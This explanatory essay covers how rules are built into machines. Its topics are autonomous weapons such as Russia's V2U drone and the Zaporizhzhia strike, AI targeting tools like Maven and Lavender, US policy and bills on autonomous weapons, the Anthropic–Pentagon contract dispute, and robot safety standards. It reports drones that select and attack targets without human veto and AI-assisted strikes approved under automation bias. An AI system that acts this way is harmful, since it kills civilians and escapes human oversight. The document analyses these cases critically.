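Some drones in the war in Ukraine have no operator veto because they have no radio link to an operator. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, reports that Russia's V2U drone lacks the parts an operator would need to control it. It flies through jamming, selects targets independently and uses visual markings to coordinate with other drones. Leaving out the link makes the drone harder to jam, but it also removes two of the six restraints, since nobody can veto the drone's choice of target or call off its attack.

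On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to that station. On the final stretch, its software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, selected a target by itself. The drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby without reaching a tank. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone using an autonomous system to kill civilians.

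*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) uses the strongest label for this weapon, "fully autonomous". Whether that label fits depends on what counts as the target. The drone was semi-autonomous if the target was the petrol station, which people selected, but it was an autonomous weapon system if the target was the tank, which the software selected. The second reading seems better, because the software determined where the warhead should go. But humans decided to attack a petrol station, where people might be present.

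The category "propane tank" limited what the drone would aim at, but it did not protect people near the tank. Nothing in the published account suggests that the software checked for them or could abort safely when the drone could not reach its target.

Outsiders know about such categories because the Russians did not encrypt them. Researchers examined a recovered computing module, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, which is a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars. They found images of the terrain and code showing which kinds of object the system would recognise and attack. The public therefore knows more about the target list of an experimental Russian drone than about Patriot's criteria, which the British inquiry describes only as "very broad".

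Ukraine's own drones are harder to classify. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes full autonomy as an aspiration and human oversight as critical in decisions to engage. However, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that drones tested by Ukrainian forces near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once someone had switched them to "Terminator mode".

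These drones also differ from Patriot in how engineers can correct them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American advocacy group, stresses that AI models are trained rather than programmed, and that their behaviour in conditions unlike their training is not reliably predictable. Rajan and Badman (2025) likewise warn that AI-powered weapons may be unreliable in unfamiliar environments. Engineers could read Patriot's criteria, see that they were too broad and narrow them. A model that has learned to recognise propane tanks has no written criteria to edit. Engineers can retrain it or require a closer match before the drone attacks, but they then have to test it again to find out what has changed.

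### AI-assisted targeting and the September 2026 hearing

With software like Maven, a person makes the final decision, and the dispute is over how much control that gives them. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on the subject on 16 September 2026. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their central warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control over decisions made with AI.

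In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026), Human Rights Watch calls for human control over the speed and scale of attacks as well as over each attack, so that decisions do not become automated in practice while a person still signs them off.

Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's AI chief about Maven's part in the Iran campaign, in which US forces delivered more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes. Officers may have had longer to check each one, since many work in parallel and planners may have studied some of the targets long before. But that pace leaves room for automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for reasons to reject it.

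Just Security also discusses Lavender, Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that commanders had set in advance how many civilian deaths they would allow in a strike on a junior militant. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine each target independently. If the report is accurate, proportionality had become a numerical limit in this case, though commanders still set it.

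No Pentagon official was on the witness list in September. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given the department's answer in the spring, when he told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." NBC Palm Springs' *Pentagon Struggles with AI Limits as Iran War Intensifies* (2026) quotes him as adding, "AI is not making lethal decisions." In written testimony to a House subcommittee in May, Stanley (2026) went further and treated the Iran campaign as proof that AI-enabled warfare works. For Stanley, the remaining question was how to extend it to more than three million users in the department.

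Hegseth's statement can be true without answering the critics. A person also decided to launch the missile at the Tornado, according to the British account. The crew had about a minute, their screen showed the wrong label, and they had been trained to trust it. Human approval restrains a weapon only if the person has time to question the machine and some information from another source. Maven's users may well have both. Figures on how long they spend on each recommendation, and how often they reject one, would help settle the matter more than assurances from either side.

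### The three questions applied to weapons

Patriot has built-in rules that change its behaviour. A correct IFF reply can prevent an engagement, and in semi-automatic mode nothing launches without an operator's approval. The Zaporizhzhia drone had at least a list of targets. The Pentagon describes Maven as sorting targets and passing them on, so the restraint on a strike is the person at the end of the workflow.

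As far as is publicly known, these systems represent only stand-ins for legal norms, such as a flight profile, a missing reply or the shape of a tank, which makes them implicit ethical agents at most. The stand-ins also protect some people much better than others. A military aircraft carries equipment that identifies it to friendly weapons so that they don't fire on it, although this failed over Kuwait. Civilians on the ground carry no such equipment, so the duty of distinction protects them only as far as the target categories happen to exclude them or a person notices them.

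The armed force that owns a weapon can loosen or remove most of its restraints. It can load broader target criteria, switch to automatic mode or build the next drone without a radio. This access is mostly intended, because commanders want to decide for themselves what the weapon may attack, whereas similar access to a robot vacuum was a security flaw.

AI-enabled weapons therefore contain built-in rules, but public evidence suggests that these rules mainly implement the operators' choices, lawful or not. No public evidence shows a fielded weapon with a component like Arkin's ethical governor, which would refuse on legal grounds to carry out an order to fire.

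## Military rules that bind people, and what they require of the software

Armed forces choose most of the restraints in their weapons, so the rules that bind those forces matter too. In the United States the main one is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from 2012 and whose latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive binds officials, commanders and weapons programmes, but a programme can comply with some clauses only by building features into the weapon.

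On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive. That deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version seems to have appeared in public by early December, though the Pentagon may have issued one without releasing it. For now, outsiders can judge the Pentagon's weapons only against the 2023 text.

### Clauses that reach the code

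The directive covers large systems and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes mines, cyber tools and anything that is not a weapon system, so software that only recommends targets to people, such as Maven, probably falls outside it.

The clause that is easiest to turn into code requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. An engineer can turn most of this into a built-in rule that checks the weapon's clock and estimated position against stored limits. The software can't check whether those limits match the intentions of the commander and operator, because it has only the numbers somebody entered.

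The clause does not settle what a weapon should do when it loses track of its position. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation, a drone may be unable to confirm that it is still inside its boundary. Breaking off is the cautious choice, but an enemy could then defeat the drone with only a jammer, so its designers will be tempted to let it continue using an estimated position. A drone without a radio, like Russia's V2U, also could not get instructions from an operator, so an American version would have to end the engagement.

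Other clauses require the controls to indicate clearly which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform, and to give transparent feedback on the system's status. In 2003, the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" did not expect one to fire. A display that made the automatic mode obvious might have prevented that mistake, although the officer was at battalion level and may not have been looking at the battery's screen.

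Operators must also have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the system's functions. This requirement does not guarantee that anyone can stop the weapon after launch. Only operator-supervised autonomous weapons must allow that, and the directive does not require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised.

The department's AI ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, go further for weapons that use AI. One calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems "that demonstrate unintended behavior". On a strict reading, the Pentagon could not field an AI-guided munition that nobody can deactivate after launch. The wording allows developers to argue that a munition complies if it detects its own faults and shuts itself down, but a munition that has misidentified a target will often not detect the error.

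The hardware and software also need protection against tampering and cyberattack, and officials must confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon must therefore accept new code readily, but only from authorised people. The Roomba's command 132 would fail the tampering requirement, because it turns off the robot's stair protection for anyone who sends it.

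Only one clause of the directive comes close to protecting civilians. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and its concept of employment together account for "risks to non-targets". A programme could do this with software that looks for people near the target, or without any software, by planning to use the weapon only against ships on the open sea. Either would satisfy the directive, so it doesn't require the weapon itself to contain any check for civilians.

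Strictly speaking, even the clauses about time limits and controls impose duties on people. The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will behave as described, and for some weapons named officials must verify the design. If a weapon has no boundary check, a reviewer has to notice, because nothing in the weapon will detect the omission.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

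The directive's best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can use "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. This does not ban weapons that fire by themselves or guarantee that a person approves each shot. The directive sets out how a programme can get an autonomous weapon approved. On the day the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

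*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual US defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that human judgment here means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. For example, a person might assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon there, and the weapon could then operate autonomously, so a single human decision before launch can cover every shot that follows.

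The flexible wording makes sense because a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile over open water needs less supervision than a drone searching for vehicles near a town, and one fixed level would not suit both. But engineers cannot test software against a word like "appropriate." The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the phrase has never been clearly defined. In practice, the officials who review a weapon decide what it means.

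### Who reviews a weapon, and which weapons skip the review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended environment requires both reviews again.

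Several kinds of weapon are exempt. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. Phalanx qualifies, and Patriot's automatic mode probably does too. The exemption makes sense for machines designed to hit incoming missiles, but restricting targets to equipment protects people only when the software can tell which equipment has people in it. The Patriot crew that killed two airmen over Kuwait thought they were shooting at a missile.

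Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must select either individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a group. By this definition, the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia was autonomous if its software picked a propane tank because the tank matched a category.

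The directive also counts some homing munitions as semi-autonomous even though they find their target after launch. They qualify only if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only targets the operator selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Two munitions with identical code can therefore fall into different classes depending on how their crews use them, and only one would need senior approval.

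The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cancel the directive's general design policy, so the weapon must still keep to its time and area limits, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that it does.

DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Pentagon officials had said almost nothing publicly about which weapons had gone through the review or with what result. According to Basumallik and colleagues, Congress has since required the Pentagon to report to it each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Pentagon must also notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons for the waiver, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver is expected to last.

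### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 requires an annual review of the directive as well as the 90-day update. The reviews are meant to keep up with AI's changing capabilities and to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could mean that a drone must not exceed its orders, a limit most critics of autonomous weapons would welcome. It could also count against a weapon that refuses an order on legal grounds, as one with Arkin's ethical governor would.

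The order doesn't require the new version to be looser, but other signs suggest it will be. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued an AI strategy memo with the line "speed wins". According to the Arms Control Association, an accompanying change in contract policy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027, with a mission to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed forces.

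Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the rapid update in a letter to Hegseth, warning of risks to American troops, allies and partners. He asked what would offset those risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) lists six questions with a deadline of 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Another was whether the department had studied the risk of an adversary deliberately causing an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allies would withdraw American access to their bases and airspace.

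The friendly-fire question is the strongest, given what happened with Patriot. The criteria in its software were too broad, and more realistic testing might have exposed the problem before the war. An update that shortens testing would remove one of the main opportunities to find such errors. But speed can also improve safety, because a slow approval process can delay a fix.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a narrower revision that would update the directive's definitions, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The case of the two identical munitions shows why that would be useful.

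### The Senate committee's list of features

Five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put much of the directive into law. A later administration could then not drop those requirements by rewriting a policy. The committee also wanted more features in the weapons themselves. As the Arms Control Association summarises the draft, covered systems would have to:

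- let human operators supervise them, and give the operators enough monitoring data to do so;
- include a way to intervene or stop the system;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also require the Pentagon to set up a repository of incidents, covering failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

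The record of targeting logic may be the most useful addition. The British inquiry into the Tornado could trace the misidentification to written criteria. With a trained model, investigators would need at least the sensor data, the category the model assigned and its confidence in that category, all stored where they would survive the explosion. A drone with a working link could transmit the record before impact. Even a complete log would not fully explain why the model chose that category, but it would show what the software received and what it did next. The incident repository would let engineers compare cases across programmes.

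The fail-safe requirement is harder to meet. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, supplied substantial parts of the committee's text. The version on govinfo calls for mechanisms that enable manual control when an autonomous system is degraded, jammed or spoofed. A sailor on a crewed ship can take over the gun, but jamming may have cut the link a pilot would need to control a drone.

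Kelly's bill allows for this by requiring such features only "to the maximum extent practicable". It requires supervision and a means of stopping the weapon only when they are "appropriate given system design". This qualification could make the requirement ineffective, because engineers who design a drone without a radio can argue that supervision during its flight is not appropriate to the design.

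The committee took most of its language from another bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. As introduced, that bill also has wide exceptions. Under Directive 3000.09, an operator-supervised system that intercepts sudden attacks skips the senior review but must still meet the general design policy. The bill would exempt the same kind of system from its main policy and design requirements as well as from the review. It would also let the Pentagon exempt a weapon that no human continuously monitors, if the secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days.

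That last exception rests on the reasonable idea that a person watching a screen is not always safer than a machine, which Hawley's account of Patriot crews supports. But the exception depends on a fair comparison between the two systems. The committee wanted the Pentagon's testing office to check that weapons work under realistic conditions, in the same year that the department proposed to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

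Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the draft as essentially banning lethal force by AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline is stronger than the draft, because the ban would depend on the same undefined phrase as the directive.

The House draft instead gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy and required procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. A programme could follow these rules about people without changing a weapon's code. ARI, which favours stronger oversight, criticised the House draft for not strengthening requirements for human control.

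The committee's bill then stalled when a vote to open debate on it failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Negotiators worked from the committee's draft and the bill that the House passed on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text. Its announcement does not mention autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether the text keeps the June provisions. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers had still not resolved all their differences. As of 8 December, the Senate's list was still a proposal, and no weapon had to contain the features on it.

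The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated the same day, does include sections on particular kinds of autonomous equipment, including one on standards for autonomous systems that protect against small drones and another that sets autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon: a rule in a contract

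A software supplier can also restrict weapons through its terms of sale. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, prohibited the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its two restrictions, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. It designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors.

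On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon replied that the law and its own policies already govern such uses, and that a private supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Both arguments have merit. A commander needs to know that software will remain available throughout a campaign, and voters can remove a government but not a company's management. But a manufacturer often knows better than its customer where a product fails, and makers of ordinary equipment also warn against untested uses.

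The word "lawful" is the weak point in the Pentagon's case, because no US statute specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban them either, and the Pentagon can waive the reviews it requires. Within months of the dispute, the president ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. A contract that allows any lawful use therefore adds no restriction of its own, and the limits on the model change whenever the law or policy does. If the contract itself banned a use, both parties would have to agree to change the ban.

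Anthropic sued in two federal courts in March. Later that month a district judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related Pentagon designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not decide whether the government had acted lawfully.

Whatever the courts decide, a contract is a rule outside the machine. If an engineer connected a model to a drone's targeting system, the contract would not stop the drone. The supplier could train the model to refuse such work, which would be a built-in rule, or cut off access if it learned of a breach, but it may not learn of one when the armed forces run the model on a classified network. A contractual rule is strongest when the armed forces cannot easily get what they need from a competitor.

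### Legal reviews and the UN talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review any new weapon they develop or acquire and determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The reviewers, usually military lawyers, ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. States don't have to publish the results.

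The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. For weapons that go through senior approval, Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding. A separate clause requires legal reviews for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including modified ones. The waiver for urgent military need does not cover that clause, so a weapon that skips senior approval should still get a legal review.

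A review can affect the software when the lawyers approve a weapon on conditions. For example, if they find that a loitering munition can distinguish radars from other objects in open desert but not in a city, they could approve it only for use away from towns. The armed force could put this condition in a manual and rely on the operator to follow it, or the engineers could store a map of built-up areas in the munition and block attacks inside them. Both methods are legally acceptable, but only the second builds the rule into the weapon.

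Trained models make these reviews harder, because a review covers only the version the lawyers examined. After engineers retrain a model on new images, it may recognise its old targets less reliably, and a lawyer can't detect this by reading the code. The directive's requirement to review modifications helps, but someone still has to decide whether a software update counts as a modification. The bill by Coons and Reed would make each verification of a weapon valid for three years and extend it to substantially similar variants. It would also let a senior official temporarily waive an updated legal review for more than a year during a real conflict, even though that is when engineers in Ukraine, for instance, have changed their drones fastest.

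A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so one state can block a text. Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026, and the group was due to report to the convention's review conference that November. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force by early December. A treaty would bind only the states that join it, and Russia voted against a 2024 General Assembly resolution on the subject.

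The experts' agreed report of 2023 is the best guide to what such a treaty might require of software. It calls on states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage, and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A weapon can check duration with a clock, area with a position estimate, and scale by counting its shots. To apply a limit on target types, its software has to recognise the kind of object it has detected.

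## Restating a norm in terms a machine can measure

Software can compare a clock reading or a count of shots with a limit, but no sensor measures injury. To program "Do not injure a human", engineers first have to write a specification, which restates the norm in quantities or categories that a machine can check. They must decide which sensor readings indicate a human, which injuries count, how much force is too much and for how long, and how reliable the check has to be. Makers of industrial robot arms have done the most of this work, because factory workers often share a bench with the arm.

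### Turning "do not injure" into a speed limit

A light curtain treats anything that breaks a beam as a person. Heat and motion sensors are more selective, but a dog also triggers them, and a motion sensor misses someone asleep on the floor. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, used a stereo camera with software that represents a person as 18 points on the body, such as elbows and knees, and a radar sensor to double-check the position. That robot's controller represents a human as a set of moving points, so it cannot account for a person whom both sensors miss.

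Pain is the usual stand-in for injury. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets limits on force and pressure for each part of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, trace these limits largely to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers measured the onset of pain at 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. Pain is a cautious choice because people usually feel it before a blunt object does lasting damage. The exact threshold is less certain, as *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports that its volunteers began to feel pain below the ISO limits. They could bear more than the limits allow, and even then very few had minor bruising. A robot that keeps to the limits may therefore hurt a healthy adult slightly but probably won't injure one.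 The limits could be too high for a toddler or a frail 90-year-old.

The force limits vary by body part. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists 65 newtons for the face, 140 for the chest or a hand (about the weight of a 14-kilogram load) and 220 for the thighs. These limits apply to sustained contact. For most of the body, ISO/TS 15066 allows at least twice as much force in a contact shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates a brief load better.

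A force limit isn't enough for a control program, though, because the force appears only once the robot has hit someone. The program needs a limit that it can apply beforehand, so engineers convert force into speed. They model the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the body part, and the spring is the soft tissue. On impact the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until both move together. At that moment the tissue is at its most compressed and the force is at its peak. The energy in the spring is then ½μv², where v is the speed at which the two met and μ is a combination of their masses:

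μ = (m_robot × m_body) / (m_robot + m_body)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest safe speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 counts half of a robot's moving mass, so an arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. A hand has an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. With the brief-contact limit of 280 newtons, the arm may approach a free hand at up to about 1.4 metres per second. The chest has the same force limit and softer tissue, but the speed limit there is about 0.6 metres per second because the chest is much heavier and can't move out of the way as easily.

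A hand caught against a bench can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as infinitely heavy. Under the sustained limit of 140 newtons, the same arm may then move at only 0.16 metres per second, about an eighth of the speed allowed for a free hand.

The speed limit depends heavily on how someone classifies the contact, and Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the definitions in the specification, ISO/TS 15066, conflict. One passage distinguishes contacts only by whether the body part can recoil, while another also considers how long the contact lasts. Suppose the arm pins a hand against the bench, detects the collision and backs off within half a second. The contact is brief, but the hand cannot recoil. An Austrian certification group published a reading that could classify this as a brief contact. If the engineer also calculates as though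 the hand were free, the limit is 1.4 metres per second instead of 0.16. Kirschner and colleagues reject that reading for a trapped hand.

The formula also uses the relative speed of the robot and the person, so the force can exceed the limit when someone runs into a stationary arm, even though the robot is operating correctly.

In 2025 ISO moved this material into its main standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) reports that the force limits are still in an annex that is formally only informative, but installers must now measure the forces and pressures in any contact the application allows. Zanella and colleagues say the limits and methods carried over unchanged, so the ambiguity about trapped hands may remain.

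ISO (2025) excludes household products and military uses from the standard, so it does not bind makers of robot vacuums or missiles. A revision of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, would cover service robots more broadly, including those for personal use, and set requirements for physical contact. In June 2026, ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval.

### Stopping before contact

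Engineers can also specify a distance instead of a force, so that the robot stops before it touches anyone. The distance it needs is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is how quickly it slows down. The robot covers vt at full speed during the delay and v²/2a while braking.

Suppose a vacuum moves at 0.3 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It travels 3 centimetres before braking and 4.5 centimetres while braking, so it has to detect a foot at least 7.5 centimetres ahead to avoid touching it. A bumper can't do this because it detects only contact. A humanoid that walks at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking, or about 0.86 metres in total. The humanoid is five times as fast but needs more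 than eleven times the distance, even though it brakes twice as hard, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

These figures are for a person who is standing still. Safety standards use a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person walking towards the humanoid covers another 1.5 metres in the 0.95 seconds the robot takes to stop, so it would have to react when the two are still about 2.4 metres apart. In a small kitchen, the robot could hardly move while anyone was there.

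The full rule for industrial arms has more terms. It adds up the person's movement, the robot's movement before and during braking, an allowance for how far a hand can intrude before the sensor detects it, and margins for error in both measured positions. Hartmann and colleagues report that this formula, unlike the force limits, is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives sample values for an arm moving at 0.3 metres per second near a hand moving at 0.8. With a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15, the hand covers 18 centimetres before the arm stops. The arm covers about 5, if it brakes evenly, and the allowances add 12. The total is roughly 35 centimetres, most of which accounts for the person's possible movement and sensor error.

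Each cautious assumption makes the robot less useful. The usual version of the rule assumes that the person keeps approaching at a constant speed. When Parma and colleagues simulated an arm under this rule for 15,000 seconds, it completed 41 laps of its task. A second arm, which used the person's acceleration to predict how close the person would come and could swerve off its path, completed 994 laps. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the second arm's wide detours could cause other collisions. Still, a factory manager whose robot completes so few laps under the usual rule will be tempted to switch it off.

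"Stop" also needs a specification. For an arm bolted to the floor, cutting the power is normally enough. A walking humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the rule was meant to protect. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the safe state of a Unitree G1 humanoid as standing still and balanced. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. The mechanical stop took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds, and the worst case, including all delays, was about 1.1 seconds. In 12 trials the researchers cut off the signals to the robot, and it stopped upright each time.

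Twelve successful trials fall far short of the certainty engineers expect of an emergency stop, which they express as the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Ding and colleagues cite a figure of about seven in a billion for a conventional design, which cuts the power through two monitored switches. They could not calculate a figure for the G1 because its stop depends on the manufacturer's balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails. An ISO standard for self-balancing industrial robots was still at the committee stage in June 2026.

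### A vacuum that spares ladybirds

The force and distance rules protect anything the sensors classify as a person. A norm that protects only some creatures depends even more on how the machine classifies what it detects. LADYBIRD, a prototype vacuum that stops for ladybirds, is a useful example because its whole moral rule fits on one page.

Oliver Bendel, who works on machine ethics at a Swiss business school, started from the view that people should not needlessly kill harmless and useful animals. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) turns this view into a robot vacuum's decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to an action. The vacuum checks whether something is in its path, whether it is an animal, and, if so, how big it is. A cat is too large to be sucked in and needs no special protection, but the vacuum stops for a ladybird and may notify the owner.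 In the prototype, the vacuum waits until the insect has moved on.

The tree works only if the robot can answer its questions. Bendel proposed a colour sensor to look for red or yellow, pattern recognition to find the spots, and image recognition to identify the whole animal. He wanted to combine them because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots. *The Robot Called HAPPY HEDGEHOG* describes a later machine in the same series, a lawnmower that spares hedgehogs. The mower's thermal camera finds warm objects, and image recognition trained on hundreds of photos then checks whether they are hedgehogs.

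Bendel calls the moral assumptions "crude and simple". The decision tree has no step for counting animals, so the vacuum treats one ladybird and an infestation alike. It also has no step for weighing the insect's life against anything else. Nor does it seem to have a branch for dead insects, so the vacuum could stay stopped in front of a dead ladybird until someone intervenes. Some owners use a vacuum specifically to get rid of spiders, and Bendel suggests that buyers could have the machine modified to suit their own views. That is sensible for spiders, but owners should not be able to change a rule that protects other people from them.

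Bendel also attaches written reasons to the branches of the tree, some moral and some about cost or safe operation. These reasons help a developer justify each choice, but the vacuum runs on the branches alone. Without the reasons, it can't infer that a bee deserves the same treatment. In Moor's terms, the vacuum is an implicit ethical agent.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Logicians write O(p) to mean that p is obligatory, P(p) that it is permitted and F(p) that it is forbidden. Obligation is enough to define the other two, since p is forbidden when not-p is obligatory and permitted when not-p isn't obligatory. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright developed the modern form of this system, called deontic logic, in 1951.

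A programmer using the notation has to choose a default for actions that no rule mentions. A vacuum's designers can reasonably permit whatever they haven't forbidden. The opposite default is safer for a weapon, and Arkin's ethical governor uses it.

Asimov's First Law contains two different norms. The first, "A robot may not injure a human", is a prohibition, which a robot can obey by doing nothing. Zanella and colleagues note that a robot could trivially meet the safety standards by staying switched off. The rest of the law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm "through inaction". This makes preventing harm an obligation, which a robot can violate by staying switched off.

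This obligation has no natural limit. Even a vacuum on its charger could be checking the house for a gas leak. To encode the clause, an engineer has to decide which people and harms it covers, how likely and how soon the harms must be, and how much the robot should give up to prevent them. A home robot could apply the rule "If a person within three metres falls and does not get up within 30 seconds, call the emergency contact." But the engineer has to choose the three metres and the 30 seconds, because nothing in the First Law supports those numbers over any others.

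Even with limits, the First Law's clause against allowing harm may be wrong for a care robot. An article in The Conversation describes an older person who wants to take a steep walk and accepts the risk of a fall. A robot that let them go would break the First Law. The article argues that, as long as only minor injury is likely, the robot should respect a competent adult's choice and neither stop them nor inform on them. An engineer would then have to define "competent" and "minor", which are harder to measure than a fall.

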